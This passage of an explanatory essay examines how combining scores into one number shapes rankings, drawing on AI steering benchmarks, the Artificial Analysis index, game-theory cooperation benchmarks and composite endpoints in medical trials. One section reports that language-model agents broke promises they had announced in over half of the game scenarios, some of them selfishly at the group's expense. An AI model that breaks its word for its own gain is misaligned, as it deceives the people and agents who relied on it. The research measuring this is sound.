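| Difference-in-means (steering with the gap between average activations) | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| Sparse autoencoders (steering with features found without labels) | 0.165 | 8–17% |

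At least 83% of the answers produced with sparse autoencoders scored zero on at least one criterion, but the average doesn't show which one. A method that never introduces the concept and one that always produces gibberish would both score zero, though the first might need stronger steering and the second weaker steering.

The main tables don't rank the methods by any other combination of the three ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the order depends on the harmonic mean. Rescoring the same answers wouldn't settle this, because Wu and colleagues also used the harmonic mean to choose how strongly to steer. For each steering method and concept, they tried 14 strengths, chose the one with the best overall score on half of the test instructions, and reported results on the other half. Under an arithmetic mean, they might often have chosen a weaker setting, because leaving the model almost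 unchanged would already earn 1.33.

As the researchers varied the steering strength, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating of any steering method at every level of the instruction rating. It would therefore probably stay ahead of the other steering methods under any rule that rewards both ratings, unless fluency reversed the result. The order of methods with similar scores is more likely to depend on the rule. For example, sparse autoencoders scored 0.165 on average, and a version that used labelled examples to select features scored 0.157.

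The low score for sparse autoencoders may also have causes unrelated to the formula. Wu and colleagues attribute part of it to poor automatic labels for the features, which can lead a researcher to steer with the wrong feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench's ratings to argue that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and plots the concept rating separately from the combined rating.

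### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Most AI indexes allow far more compensation. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used index of language models, and version 5, from October 2026, is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, four categories each have a quarter of the weight:

| Category | Tests and weights |
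|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) 15%, AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business apps) 5%, GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2, hard subset 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) 15%, HLE-Diamond (expert questions) 10% |

In some of the tests, good work on a task cannot offset certain failures. On AutomationBench-AA, an agent that breaks a rule gets zero for that task, even if it achieved every goal. An agent that achieves 40% of the goals without breaking a rule gets 40%. FrontierCode gives zero to a code change that fails any check marked as blocking.

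But these penalties shrink when the index averages the tests. A model that scores 60% on AutomationBench-AA gets 3 index points from it. If the model started breaking a rule on every task, it would lose those 3 points, but a 20-point gain on FrontierCode would offset the loss. A buyer who cares about broken rules should therefore look at the separate AutomationBench-AA result.

The exchange rate can also depend on how the company rescales a test. It measures AA-Briefcase in Elo points, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. It converts a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points, the same as a gain of 5 percentage points on FrontierCode. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same 100 points would add twice as much, although the stated weight would still be 15%.

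The index's tests and weights change quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed ten weights for version 4.1. Version 5 omits tests that made up 54% of the weight in version 4.1, and new tests make up 55% of its weight. Among the tests that remain in updated form, Terminal-Bench's weight fell from 16% to 10% and CritPt's rose from 6% to 10%.

Weight changes of that size can reorder models even when their scores stay the same. Suppose model X leads by 10 points on Terminal-Bench, model Y leads by 12 on CritPt, and they tie on everything else. With the June weights, X's lead adds 1.6 index points and Y's adds 0.7, so X ranks higher. With the version 5 weights, X's lead adds 1.0 and Y's adds 1.2, so Y ranks higher.

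The company has said that rankings remained "largely consistent" after an update in August, but that update mainly replaced the models that grade answers and changed the version of one test, so it is weak evidence about the much larger changes since then. The fairest check is to compare the same models under the old and new versions of the index. Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) makes this possible by listing the totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 side by side. Comparing one model's old score with another model's new one would confuse a change in the models with a change in the index.

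### Weights for developers who respond to them

A benchmark's weights can describe what a user values, but they also affect which abilities developers improve, because developers work to raise the scores that people watch. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) ask what weights a benchmark's designer should choose given this effect. They adapt an economic model of how to pay an employee who has several tasks when the employer can measure the results only imperfectly.

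With one test item, the model works as follows. Society values a point on the item at w, and the designer gives it a weight of v in the published score. The developer spends effort until another point would cost more than it adds to the score. If x measures how cheaply effort improves the item, the item's expected score rises by xv and the effort costs xv²/2. Results also vary by chance, with variance s, and a developer with an aversion to risk of r treats this as a cost of rsv²/2. Society's net benefit is

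wxv − xv²/2 − rsv²/2

and it is highest when

v = w × x / (x + rs)

The best weight is therefore the item's social value, reduced when the item is noisy or hard to improve. If w is 1 and rs is 1, an item with x = 4 should get a weight of 0.8 and one with x = 1 should get 0.5. If noise quadruples rs, the second item's weight falls to 0.2. If the developer doesn't mind risk, r is zero and v equals w, so how easily an item improves doesn't affect its weight.

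With many items, the formula becomes v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where w is the list of values and v is the list of weights. Σ describes how the items vary by chance, and M describes how easily effort improves each item and which items improve together.

Haupt and colleagues then estimated the three ingredients separately for items from OLMES, a set of standard tests that includes MMLU and HellaSwag:

- For social value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. A language model matched each test item to types of work.
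- For ease of improvement, they compared versions of a model with 4 billion parameters that had received different amounts of each kind of training.
- For variance, they compared training runs of a model with 410 million parameters that differed only in the random seed.

Few items matched the work that workers most wanted AI to do. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items had at least one general-knowledge item that scored higher on both automation and assistance. Training on example answers required the fewest resources to improve half of the items, while further training on general text required the fewest for only 14%. The researchers infer that equal weights could lead developers to favour skills that are easy to teach with example answers. After adjusting for difficulty, they found that HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU.

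The low value of mathematics depends on whom the designer asks. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leaves out consumers, students, scientists and the risks of AI, and a designer who cared mainly about scientific discovery could give mathematics a high value. Their estimates also come from two small models of different families, which may be a poor guide to how the largest models improve. They haven't yet combined the three ingredients into a final set of weights, which would require choosing a value for r.

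Another assumption of the model is that a higher score is itself valuable to society. A developer who trains on leaked test questions raises the score without improving the ability being tested, and an item whose score is easy to raise this way would get too much weight. The designer would have to lower w for such items, and would need to know in advance which ones developers can game.

The adjustment is useful only when developers respond to the score. A hospital comparing two finished systems, for example, can't affect how their developers trained them. It should set the weights by what it values and reduce noise by testing on more cases, because giving a valuable outcome less weight would make the score a worse guide to its choice.

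## A worked case: rules meant to make AI agents cooperate

Adding outcomes, multiplying them and taking the lowest are also ways to combine the interests of different people. If a decision gives two people different payoffs, scoring it with one number requires a rule for combining the payoffs, which economists call a *welfare function*. AI researchers now use welfare functions to judge how AI agents treat each other, and whether new rules, such as letting agents sign contracts, make them cooperate more.

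*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,535 scenarios in which two parties each choose between two actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. In one scenario, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster. A language model advises each minister without seeing the advice given to the other. The researchers paired each of 15 models with a copy of itself, then tested five *mechanisms* (changes to the rules or to what the players know) on six models.

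### Six games

Each scenario follows one of six standard games from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The most common are the Prisoner's Dilemma (490 scenarios) and Chicken (379). These payoffs are examples of each:

| What the players do | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (in Chicken, both yield) | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| One cooperates, the other doesn't | 0 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
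| Neither cooperates | 1 and 1 | −10 and −10 |

The weapons scenario has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player always gets more by refusing to cooperate, or *defecting*. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players follow their own interest, they therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

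Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver's best choice depends on what the other does. If the other yields, driving on gives a payoff of 5 and yielding gives 3. If the other drives on, yielding gives 1 and driving on gives −10, because the two crash, which is the worst result for both.

The other games are mostly about matching the other player:

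- In Stag Hunt (317 scenarios), both do best by joining a risky project, but a player who expects the other to stay out should play safe.
- In Coordination (180), the players only need to make the same choice.
- In Battle of the Sexes (141), they want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.
- In No Conflict (28), one choice is best for both, whatever the other does.

### Three welfare functions and a test of stability

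Cobben and colleagues use three welfare functions. If the players' payoffs are r and c, they are:

- utilitarian welfare, r + c
- Rawlsian welfare, the lower of r and c, named after the philosopher John Rawls
- Nash welfare, r × c, named after the mathematician John Nash.

For each function, a model's *accuracy* is the share of scenarios in which the two choices together produce the highest possible welfare. Without any mechanism, the models reached the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios.

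All three functions score mutual cooperation highest in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, but they differ in the Chicken example. The total is 6 whether one player yields or both do, so utilitarian welfare rates these outcomes equally. Rawlsian welfare is 3 if both yield and 1 if only one does. The plain product is also higher if both yield, at 9 rather than 5, but it is 100 for a crash, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. Nash welfare therefore makes sense only if no payoff is negative. Adding 10 to every payoff before multiplying gives 169 if both yield, 165 if one does and 0 for a crash. The amount added can affect which outcome scores highest, just as the choice of minimum income affected exchange rates in the Human Development Index.

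The researchers also report *Nash-equilibrium accuracy*, the share of scenarios in which the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium. Two choices form an equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. In Chicken, if the players don't choose at random, an equilibrium is any outcome where one yields and the other drives on.

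### The metric orders the mechanisms

The two kinds of accuracy give very different verdicts on the mechanisms. Of the five, contracts gained the least utilitarian accuracy and the most equilibrium accuracy:

| Mechanism | Change in utilitarian accuracy | Change in equilibrium accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Mediator | +0.31 | −0.02 |

Cobben and colleagues treat only utilitarian accuracy as a measure of good outcomes. Equilibrium accuracy measures whether choices are stable, and a stable outcome can be bad for everyone. They therefore interpret low equilibrium accuracy in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a sign that models are pursuing the common good rather than making mistakes. Two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and reached the equilibrium in 1%, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in 2% and reached the equilibrium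 in 91%. Averaged over the six games, Grok had the highest equilibrium accuracy of all 15 models.

The two metrics also moved in opposite directions when the researchers replaced each Prisoner's Dilemma story with a bare table of payoffs. Average utilitarian accuracy fell from 0.50 to about 0.03, while equilibrium accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.91. Someone who wants models to calculate their own best reply could call this an improvement, even though cooperation almost disappeared.

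The mechanisms themselves are short texts added to each player's prompt:

| Mechanism | What the text tells each player |
|---|---|
| Messages | The other party says it will take a certain action |
| Contracts | A contract binds the other party to a certain action |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends that you take a certain action |
| Penalties | You will pay a penalty unless you take a certain action |
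| Payments | The other party will pay you to take a certain action |

The action named in the text always leads to the highest Nash welfare, and usually to the highest total as well. The mediator, penalty and payment texts therefore usually point the model to the choice that utilitarian accuracy rewards, so part of the mediator's 0.31 gain may come only from models following advice. The message and contract texts instead describe the other player's choice, and the model has to work out its own reply.

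An earlier version of the paper, with 2,009 scenarios and eight models, shows a similar divide. Equilibrium accuracy rose by 0.03 with messages and 0.04 with contracts, but fell by 0.06 with each of the other mechanisms. The gains in utilitarian accuracy were much closer together, from 0.13 for contracts to 0.18 for the mediator. The order of contracts and the mediator is therefore better established than the size of the gap between them.

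Equilibrium accuracy also counts some sensible behaviour as failure. Suppose a penalty takes 3 points from anyone who defects in the example Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting then earns 2 points instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and −2 instead of 1 if the other player defects. Cooperation is better in both cases, so mutual cooperation becomes the equilibrium. But the benchmark's mechanisms change only the text, not the payoffs used for scoring, so a model that cooperates to avoid the penalty scores lower on equilibrium accuracy.

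### What the gain of 0.03 hides

The small overall gain from contracts hides a serious harm in Chicken. The share of Chicken scenarios that ended in a crash was 6% without a mechanism, 26% with messages, and 38% with contracts.

This happens because of how the prompts are worded. In most Chicken scenarios, Nash welfare is highest when both players yield, so the contract text tells each player that the other must yield. A player who expects the other to yield does best by driving on, which earns 5 points instead of 3. Both players receive the same assurance and take advice from the same model, so both may drive on and crash. The message text creates the same temptation, though a stated intention is a weaker reason to drive on than a binding contract.

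A contract that actually bound even one player to yield would make a crash impossible. In the benchmark, each player learns that the other is bound to yield, but neither learns of any obligation of its own, and nothing stops either from driving on. The crashes are therefore weak evidence against contracts, and better evidence that it is dangerous to tell each of two agents separately that the other will yield.

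Chicken makes up about a quarter of the scenarios. As a rough estimate, if accuracy there fell by the same 32 points as the crash rate rose, that alone would lower overall accuracy by about 8 points. Accuracy in the other games would then have to rise by about 14 points on average to produce the overall gain of 3 points. Contracts would therefore be useful in those games and dangerous in Chicken, but the overall score would show only a small improvement.

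### Accuracy and mean welfare

Even within Chicken, accuracy doesn't show how bad the failures are, because each scenario scores 1 for the best available outcome and 0 for anything else. The alternative is *mean welfare*, the average welfare that the players obtain.

Here is an illustration. Suppose every outcome in Chicken except a crash has a total payoff of 6, as in the example above. All these outcomes are then optimal, so accuracy is simply the share of scenarios without a crash. The crash rates of 6% and 38% come from the benchmark, but the payoffs are invented:

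| | If a crash totals −2 | If a crash totals −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without contracts | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy with contracts | 62% | 62% |
| Mean welfare without contracts | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Mean welfare with contracts | 3.0 | −3.9 |
| Fall in mean welfare | 2.6 | 8.3 |

Accuracy falls by 32 points in both columns. Mean welfare falls by the increase in the crash rate times the welfare lost per crash, or 0.32 × 8 in one column and 0.32 × 26 in the other. The contracts might be worth keeping for their benefits in other games if a crash stands for a minor trade dispute, but probably not if it stands for a war, even though their accuracy would be the same in both cases.

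Accuracy also gives a nearly optimal outcome the same score as a disastrous one. In 61% of the benchmark's Chicken scenarios, the total payoff is highest when both players yield, so an outcome in which only one yields scores zero, the same as a crash. Yet in 69% of Chicken scenarios, the total when one player yields and the total when both do differ by no more than a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs any player could get.

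Mean welfare also has a weakness, because it depends on the exact payoffs, which GPT-5.1 made up following instructions about their order and range. Doubling all the payoffs in one scenario would double that scenario's influence on mean welfare, though nobody has measured whether its stakes are twice as high. Accuracy depends only on which outcome is best. A researcher who trusts the order of the payoffs but not their size has good reason to prefer accuracy, and can also report the crash rate, which doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs either.

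### How stable the results are

Cobben and colleagues found that all three welfare functions agree on the best outcome in 90% of scenarios, so the choice between them matters less than the Chicken example might suggest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, for instance, mutual cooperation always has the highest total and the highest minimum.

They also tested whether their results depend on the invented payoffs. For each scenario, they drew 1,000 new sets of payoffs that kept the original order and rescored the models' existing choices. The ranking of models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and no model moved more than two places. Scores fell by an average of 8 points, entirely because of Chicken, where the best outcome changed in 67% of draws.

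This is good evidence that the comparison between models doesn't depend on particular numbers, although the test could affect only a quarter of the scenarios. In the four games other than Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the order of the payoffs already determines which outcome is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it doesn't, but the researchers drew only payoffs that kept mutual cooperation best. The test also doesn't show how the models or mechanisms would rank by mean welfare, because it depends only on which outcome is best, not on how much worse the others are.

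The ranking is more sensitive to how much each game counts. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash change places depending on whether all scenarios or all games have equal weight:

| Game | Scenarios | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Chicken | 379 | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Coordination | 180 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
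| No Conflict | 28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Equal weight per scenario** | | **0.67** | **0.63** |
| **Equal weight per game** | | **about 0.71** | **about 0.73** |

GPT-5 Mini leads by scenario because the Prisoner's Dilemma makes up almost a third of the benchmark. That share depends on how many entries in the risk catalogue fitted each game and how many of the resulting scenarios passed an automatic quality check, not on a judgement about the game's importance. The check kept 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios but only 65% of those for the Stag Hunt, where Gemini 3 Flash has its largest lead.

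The reversal is small. Cobben and colleagues also ran most of the models five times on a sample of 50 scenarios from each game, except No Conflict, which had 28. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.734 and GPT-5 Mini 0.728, effectively a tie. Counting the games equally therefore removes GPT-5 Mini's lead but doesn't firmly establish that Gemini 3 Flash is better.

### Payoffs before and after models compete

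*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares mechanisms by the payoffs that models earn. Six models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other dilemmas against each other in every combination. The researchers rescale the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates fully.

One of their metrics is the mean payoff over all combinations of models. Another, which they call *fitness*, accounts for users switching to models that earn more. To compute it, they simulate 1,000 steps in which models with above-average payoffs become more common, then measure payoffs in the resulting population.

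| Mechanism | Mean payoff | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation (new partners see a player's past choices) | 0.23–0.32 | not available |
| Repetition (the same players meet again) | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation (a third party acts for players who delegate to it) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts (players agree payments that depend on their actions) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

On mean payoff, contracts lead repetition by 0.21. On fitness, repetition, mediation and contracts are almost identical because all three reach the ceiling. Fitness weights each model by its share of the final population, so models that do badly hardly count. Under contracts, for example, GPT-4o had a fitness of only 0.37. The operator of a marketplace that must admit any model would learn more from the mean payoff. An operator who expects weak models to disappear could choose repetition, which needs no outside enforcement.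 The ranking by mean payoff is tentative, since the reported margins are 0.04 for contracts, 0.08 for mediation and 0.14 for repetition.

Contracts rank first in CoopEval and last in GT-HarmBench, but the word means different things in the two benchmarks. In CoopEval, the models propose contracts, vote on them and decide whether to accept the winner, which then changes the payoffs. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If a contract makes the defector pay the cooperator 2, the defector gets 1 instead of 3 and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. None of CoopEval's four dilemmas is Chicken, so it couldn't have revealed the crashes.

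A model can get a high payoff without cooperating well. Contract payments move points from one player to another, so a model can gain at its partner's expense. Under contracts, a version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had a mean payoff of 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

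GT-HarmBench's main scores can't show this because each model plays against itself. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, Claude 4.5 Opus's utilitarian accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.67, while Grok 4.1 Fast's rose from 0.35 to 0.39. Opus's score fell because mutual cooperation also requires a cooperative partner, even though Opus itself hadn't become less cooperative.

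### Defining harm to the group

Researchers who study group outcomes must also decide what counts as harm to the group. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models keep their promises in six games. They told each model which actions it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios.

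Shi and colleagues then sorted the broken promises by who would gain if the other players kept theirs:

| Type | The model's own payoff | Group welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Doesn't fall |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Rises |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B both broke 56.6% of their promises, but Qwen did so selfishly more often, in about 22% of scenarios compared with about 14% for Claude. Selfish cases therefore made up about two-fifths of Qwen's broken promises and about a quarter of Claude's. The overall rate doesn't show this difference, which would matter to anyone choosing an agent to manage a shared resource.

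The measure of group welfare varies between games. In three, it is a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a shared lake collapses from overfishing. In two, it is a total, such as the number of tokens players contribute to a common pool. In the sixth, the Weakest Link, it is the lowest effort any player makes.

These definitions affect which broken promises count as selfish. Suppose three people fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish. Each announces a catch of two, but one then takes five. The total is nine and the lake survives, so by the yes-or-no measure the group is no worse off and the broken promise is a win-win. If group welfare were instead measured by how many more fish people could safely catch, it would fall from three to zero and the same act would be selfish. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions could move cases between categories.

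The results also depend on the mix of games. In the game with a common pool, every broken promise that benefits the model harms the group, while in some other games none does. A benchmark with more common-pool games would therefore make the same models look more selfish. To allow for this, the researchers also calculate how often models took each kind of opportunity to break a promise. Models took 72.9% of win-win opportunities and 38.4% of selfish ones.

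### A six-part scorecard

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, report several measures for each mechanism and don't add them up. They simulated three situations in which people can lose by acting only to protect themselves:

- In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they fear that others will.
- In debt rollover, lenders demand repayment from a borrower who could pay them all later.
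- In crowdfunding, backers wait for others to pledge first, and a good project may never start.

Seven models played each situation five times with no mechanism and five times with each of three mechanisms. Under paid commitments, the *central player* (the bank, borrower or project founder) pays participants to stay in. Under unpaid agreements, the central player asks them to commit without payment. Under coalitions, the participants organize themselves.

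The scorecard has six measures, all with higher values as better. Most of the values below come from averaging the paper's results over the three situations, and those for consistency are estimates from its standard errors:

| Measure | No mechanism | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare (0 = worst possible, 1 = best) | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
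| Success rate | 39% | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Central player's payoff | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Welfare in the weakest situation | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Share of participants who commit early | 0 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Consistency across models | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Coalitions have the highest total welfare, but unpaid agreements do better in the weakest situation. Someone who doesn't know which kind of crisis to expect might reasonably prefer the unpaid agreements. Success means that the bank survives, the borrower pays every debt or the project starts. Unpaid agreements also lead in success rate, but only by one run out of 105, which is too small a difference to show which mechanism is better.

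The difference between success and welfare is clearest in crowdfunding. With paid commitments, 97% of projects started, compared with 86% under coalitions, but welfare was lower, at 0.82 against 0.92. Successful projects took an average of 3.3 rounds to start under paid commitments and 1.3 under coalitions, and pledged money earns nothing until a project starts. With Claude Sonnet, paid commitments raised the number of successful projects from none to five out of five, yet welfare fell from 0.63 to 0.59. Backers in this simulation get their money back if a project fails, so a late success can be worse for welfare than no project at all.

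An average of the six measures would be a poor summary. Total welfare, success and welfare in the weakest situation all come from the same runs, so an average would partly count the same result three times. Early commitment describes how a mechanism works more than what it achieves, and the researchers set it to zero when there is no mechanism because nobody can commit without one.

Consistency is the most misleading measure when read alone. Fu and colleagues define it as 1 minus the standard deviation of the models' welfare scores, averaged over the three situations. Consistency is highest with no mechanism, largely because most models fail in the same way without one. Four of the seven lost every bank run, and four had almost no welfare in debt rollover. A mechanism that helps some failing models but not others lowers consistency, even if it leaves no model worse off.

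## Comparing outcomes by severity instead of adding them

Averaging deaths and hospital admissions requires deciding how many admissions are as bad as one death. Medical researchers often avoid that decision by counting every bad event equally, whether it is a hospital stay or a death. More recently, some have instead compared patients on the worst outcome first and used milder outcomes only to break ties.

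### Counting any event as one

A *composite endpoint* is an outcome that a patient has if any one of several events happens, such as a death, a heart attack or a hospital admission. According to *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* (Dayan, Grant and colleagues, 2024), its main benefit is that more patients have an event, so a trial needs fewer participants. Suppose 5 in 100 untreated patients die and another 30 go into hospital, and a treatment cuts both figures by a fifth. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a trial needs about 6,700 patients per group to detect the fall in deaths, but only 690 to detect the fall in the composite. A composite also avoids the corrections that researchers must make when they test several main outcomes separately, as *The need for further guidance on the handling of multiple outcomes* notes.

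The result is easy to interpret if the treatment affects all the events in much the same way. Here is a treatment that doesn't, with no patient counted twice:

| Per 100 patients | Without treatment | With treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5 | 8 | +60% |
| Hospital admissions | 30 | 20 | −33% |
| Composite | 35 | 28 | −20% |

A researcher could truthfully report that the treatment reduced "death or hospital admission" by 20%, although three more patients in every 100 died.

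### How often milder events drive the result

*Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 114 heart trials published in 2002 and 2003 and found that milder events were both more common and more responsive to treatment. Eleven doctors sorted the events into five levels of importance to patients, from death to minor symptoms. In a typical untreated group, 3.3% of patients died and 12.3% had a moderate event, such as an admission for chest pain. On average, treatments reduced the risk of death by 8% and the risk of minor events by 33%.

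The researchers had enough data to separate very serious events from moderate or minor ones in 46 composite outcomes. Of these, 27 showed a statistically significant effect, but only seven still did when the researchers excluded the moderate and minor events. Part of that drop comes from having fewer events to analyse, so it doesn't show that the other 20 treatments failed to prevent serious harm. But the typical reduction in risk also shrank, from 24% to 17%.

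One example is a trial of the blood pressure drug irbesartan in people with diabetic kidney disease. The risk of the composite outcome was 24% lower with irbesartan than with a rival drug. The risk of a doubling in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney damage, was 39% lower. The risk of death was 5% higher, though the data were compatible with anything from a 22% fall to a 42% rise.

Summaries of trials often hide such differences. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* examined 40 trials from 2008, 16 of which had a statistically significant result for the composite outcome. In 11 of those 16, the abstract's conclusion wrongly implied that the benefit extended to the most important event.

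More recent reviews find similar problems in other fields. Walker, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials*, found 76 trials that used composites. They could compare the components in 58 of these trials, and all the components moved in the same direction in only 33. Chance alone would produce some disagreement, especially in small trials. The typical trial with a composite enrolled 409 patients, compared with 584 for other trials. The two groups reported significant results about equally often (19.7% and 17.8%).

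Composites can also understate a benefit. Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou (2026), in *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, studied 38 composites from eight trials of kidney drugs. They used hazard ratios, which divide the rate of events with treatment by the rate without it, and calculated

ln(hazard ratio for the composite) / ln(hazard ratio for the serious event)

A value of 1 means the two effects are equal, and a value above 1 means the composite overstates how well the treatment prevents the serious event. In the DAPA-CKD trial, the hazard ratios were 0.61 for the composite and 0.81 for cardiovascular death, which gives a value of about 2.3. In the SCORED trial, comparing a composite that included a moderate loss of kidney function with kidney failure gave a value of 0.51, so the composite showed only about half the treatment's effect on kidney failure.

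The effect on most composites was within 20% of the effect on the serious event when that event made up 50–75% of the total. The number of components made no clear difference. But the drugs in these trials mostly worked, so we can learn little from these results about how often a composite hides harm.

### A cholesterol drug, event by event

The CLEAR Outcomes trial tested bempedoic acid, a cholesterol drug, in 13,970 people who were at risk of heart disease and could not or would not take full doses of statins. Nissen, Lincoff and colleagues (2023), in *Bempedoic Acid and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Statin-Intolerant Patients*, followed them for a median of 40.6 months. The composite combined four events, and a patient can appear in more than one row:

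| Event | Bempedoic acid (6,992 people) | Placebo (6,978 people) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 819 | 927 | 0.87 (0.79–0.96) |
| Procedure to restore blood flow to the heart | 435 | 529 | 0.81 (0.72–0.92) |
| Heart attack | 261 | 334 | 0.77 (0.66–0.91) |
| Stroke | 135 | 158 | 0.85 (0.67–1.07) |
| Cardiovascular death | 269 | 257 | 1.04 (0.88–1.24) |

The composite fell by 13%, mainly because of fewer procedures and heart attacks. The interval for cardiovascular death runs from a 12% fall to a 24% rise, so the trial shows neither a benefit nor a harm for that outcome. Nissen and colleagues suggest that a longer trial might be needed to show an effect on deaths. Preventing heart attacks is valuable in itself, so the composite wasn't misleading about the drug's usefulness, but a reader could easily assume that the drug saved lives.

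The American College of Cardiology's *Cholesterol Lowering via Bempedoic Acid, an ACL-Inhibiting Regimen* (2023) concludes that the drug "improves long-term CV outcomes". It gives the rates of death from any cause (6.2% with the drug and 6.0% without) but not of cardiovascular death, which is part of the composite. It also lists side effects that no version of the composite includes. Per 1,000 patients, about 16 fewer had one of the composite's four events with the drug, while 10 more had gout and 10 more had gallstones.

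### The win ratio

The *win ratio* uses the same events but puts them in order of severity. Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011), in *The win ratio*, outlined the method, and the statistician Stuart Pocock and colleagues published it in full in 2012. With two outcomes, it works as follows:

1. Rank the outcomes from worst to mildest, such as death and then hospital admission.
2. Pair every treated patient with every untreated patient.
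3. In each pair, look only at the period for which researchers followed both patients. If either died, the one who lived longer wins.
4. If neither died, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins.
5. If neither went into hospital, the pair is a tie.
6. Divide the treated patients' wins by their losses.

Comparing outcomes by severity corrects a fault in the usual analysis of composite outcomes, which counts only each patient's first event. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) describes a heart failure trial in which 148 of 463 cardiovascular deaths came after a hospital admission, so the composite left them out.

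Comparing outcomes by severity works well when the worst outcome is common and the treatment affects it. In PARTNER, a trial of a heart valve procedure, about half of the untreated patients died. The win ratio, which is the number of pairs treated patients won divided by the number they lost, was 1.87. The percentage of pairs they won was 26.8 points higher than the percentage they lost, and deaths accounted for 18.6 of those points.

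The results are less reassuring for the invented treatment that raised deaths from 5 to 8 and cut admissions from 30 to 20. With 100 patients in each group there are 10,000 pairs. For simplicity, suppose that only whether an event happened matters, not when. Treated patients win on death when they survive and the untreated patient dies, which happens in 92 × 5 = 460 pairs. They lose on death in 8 × 95 = 760 pairs. Both patients survive in 92 × 95 = 8,740 pairs, which go on to the second tier:

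| Tier | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 460 | 760 | −300 |
| Hospital admission | 2,160 | 1,300 | +860 |
| Total | 2,620 | 2,060 | +560 |

The win ratio is 2,620/2,060, or 1.27, so the treatment still looks better. It would look slightly better even if 12 treated patients died instead of 8, as long as admissions stayed at 20.

The win ratio compares deaths first within each pair of patients, but deaths don't dominate the total. A treated patient who dies loses to 95 of the 100 untreated patients and beats none, for a net score of −95. One who is admitted to hospital beats 5 and loses to 65, for −60. One who avoids both beats 35 and loses to none, for +35. Preventing an admission therefore adds 95 to the total, while preventing a death and keeping the patient out of hospital adds 130. The win ratio thus counts an admission as about 73% as bad as a death, not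 much less than the 100% implied by a composite. The 73% follows from how common each outcome is among the untreated patients, not from a deliberate choice.

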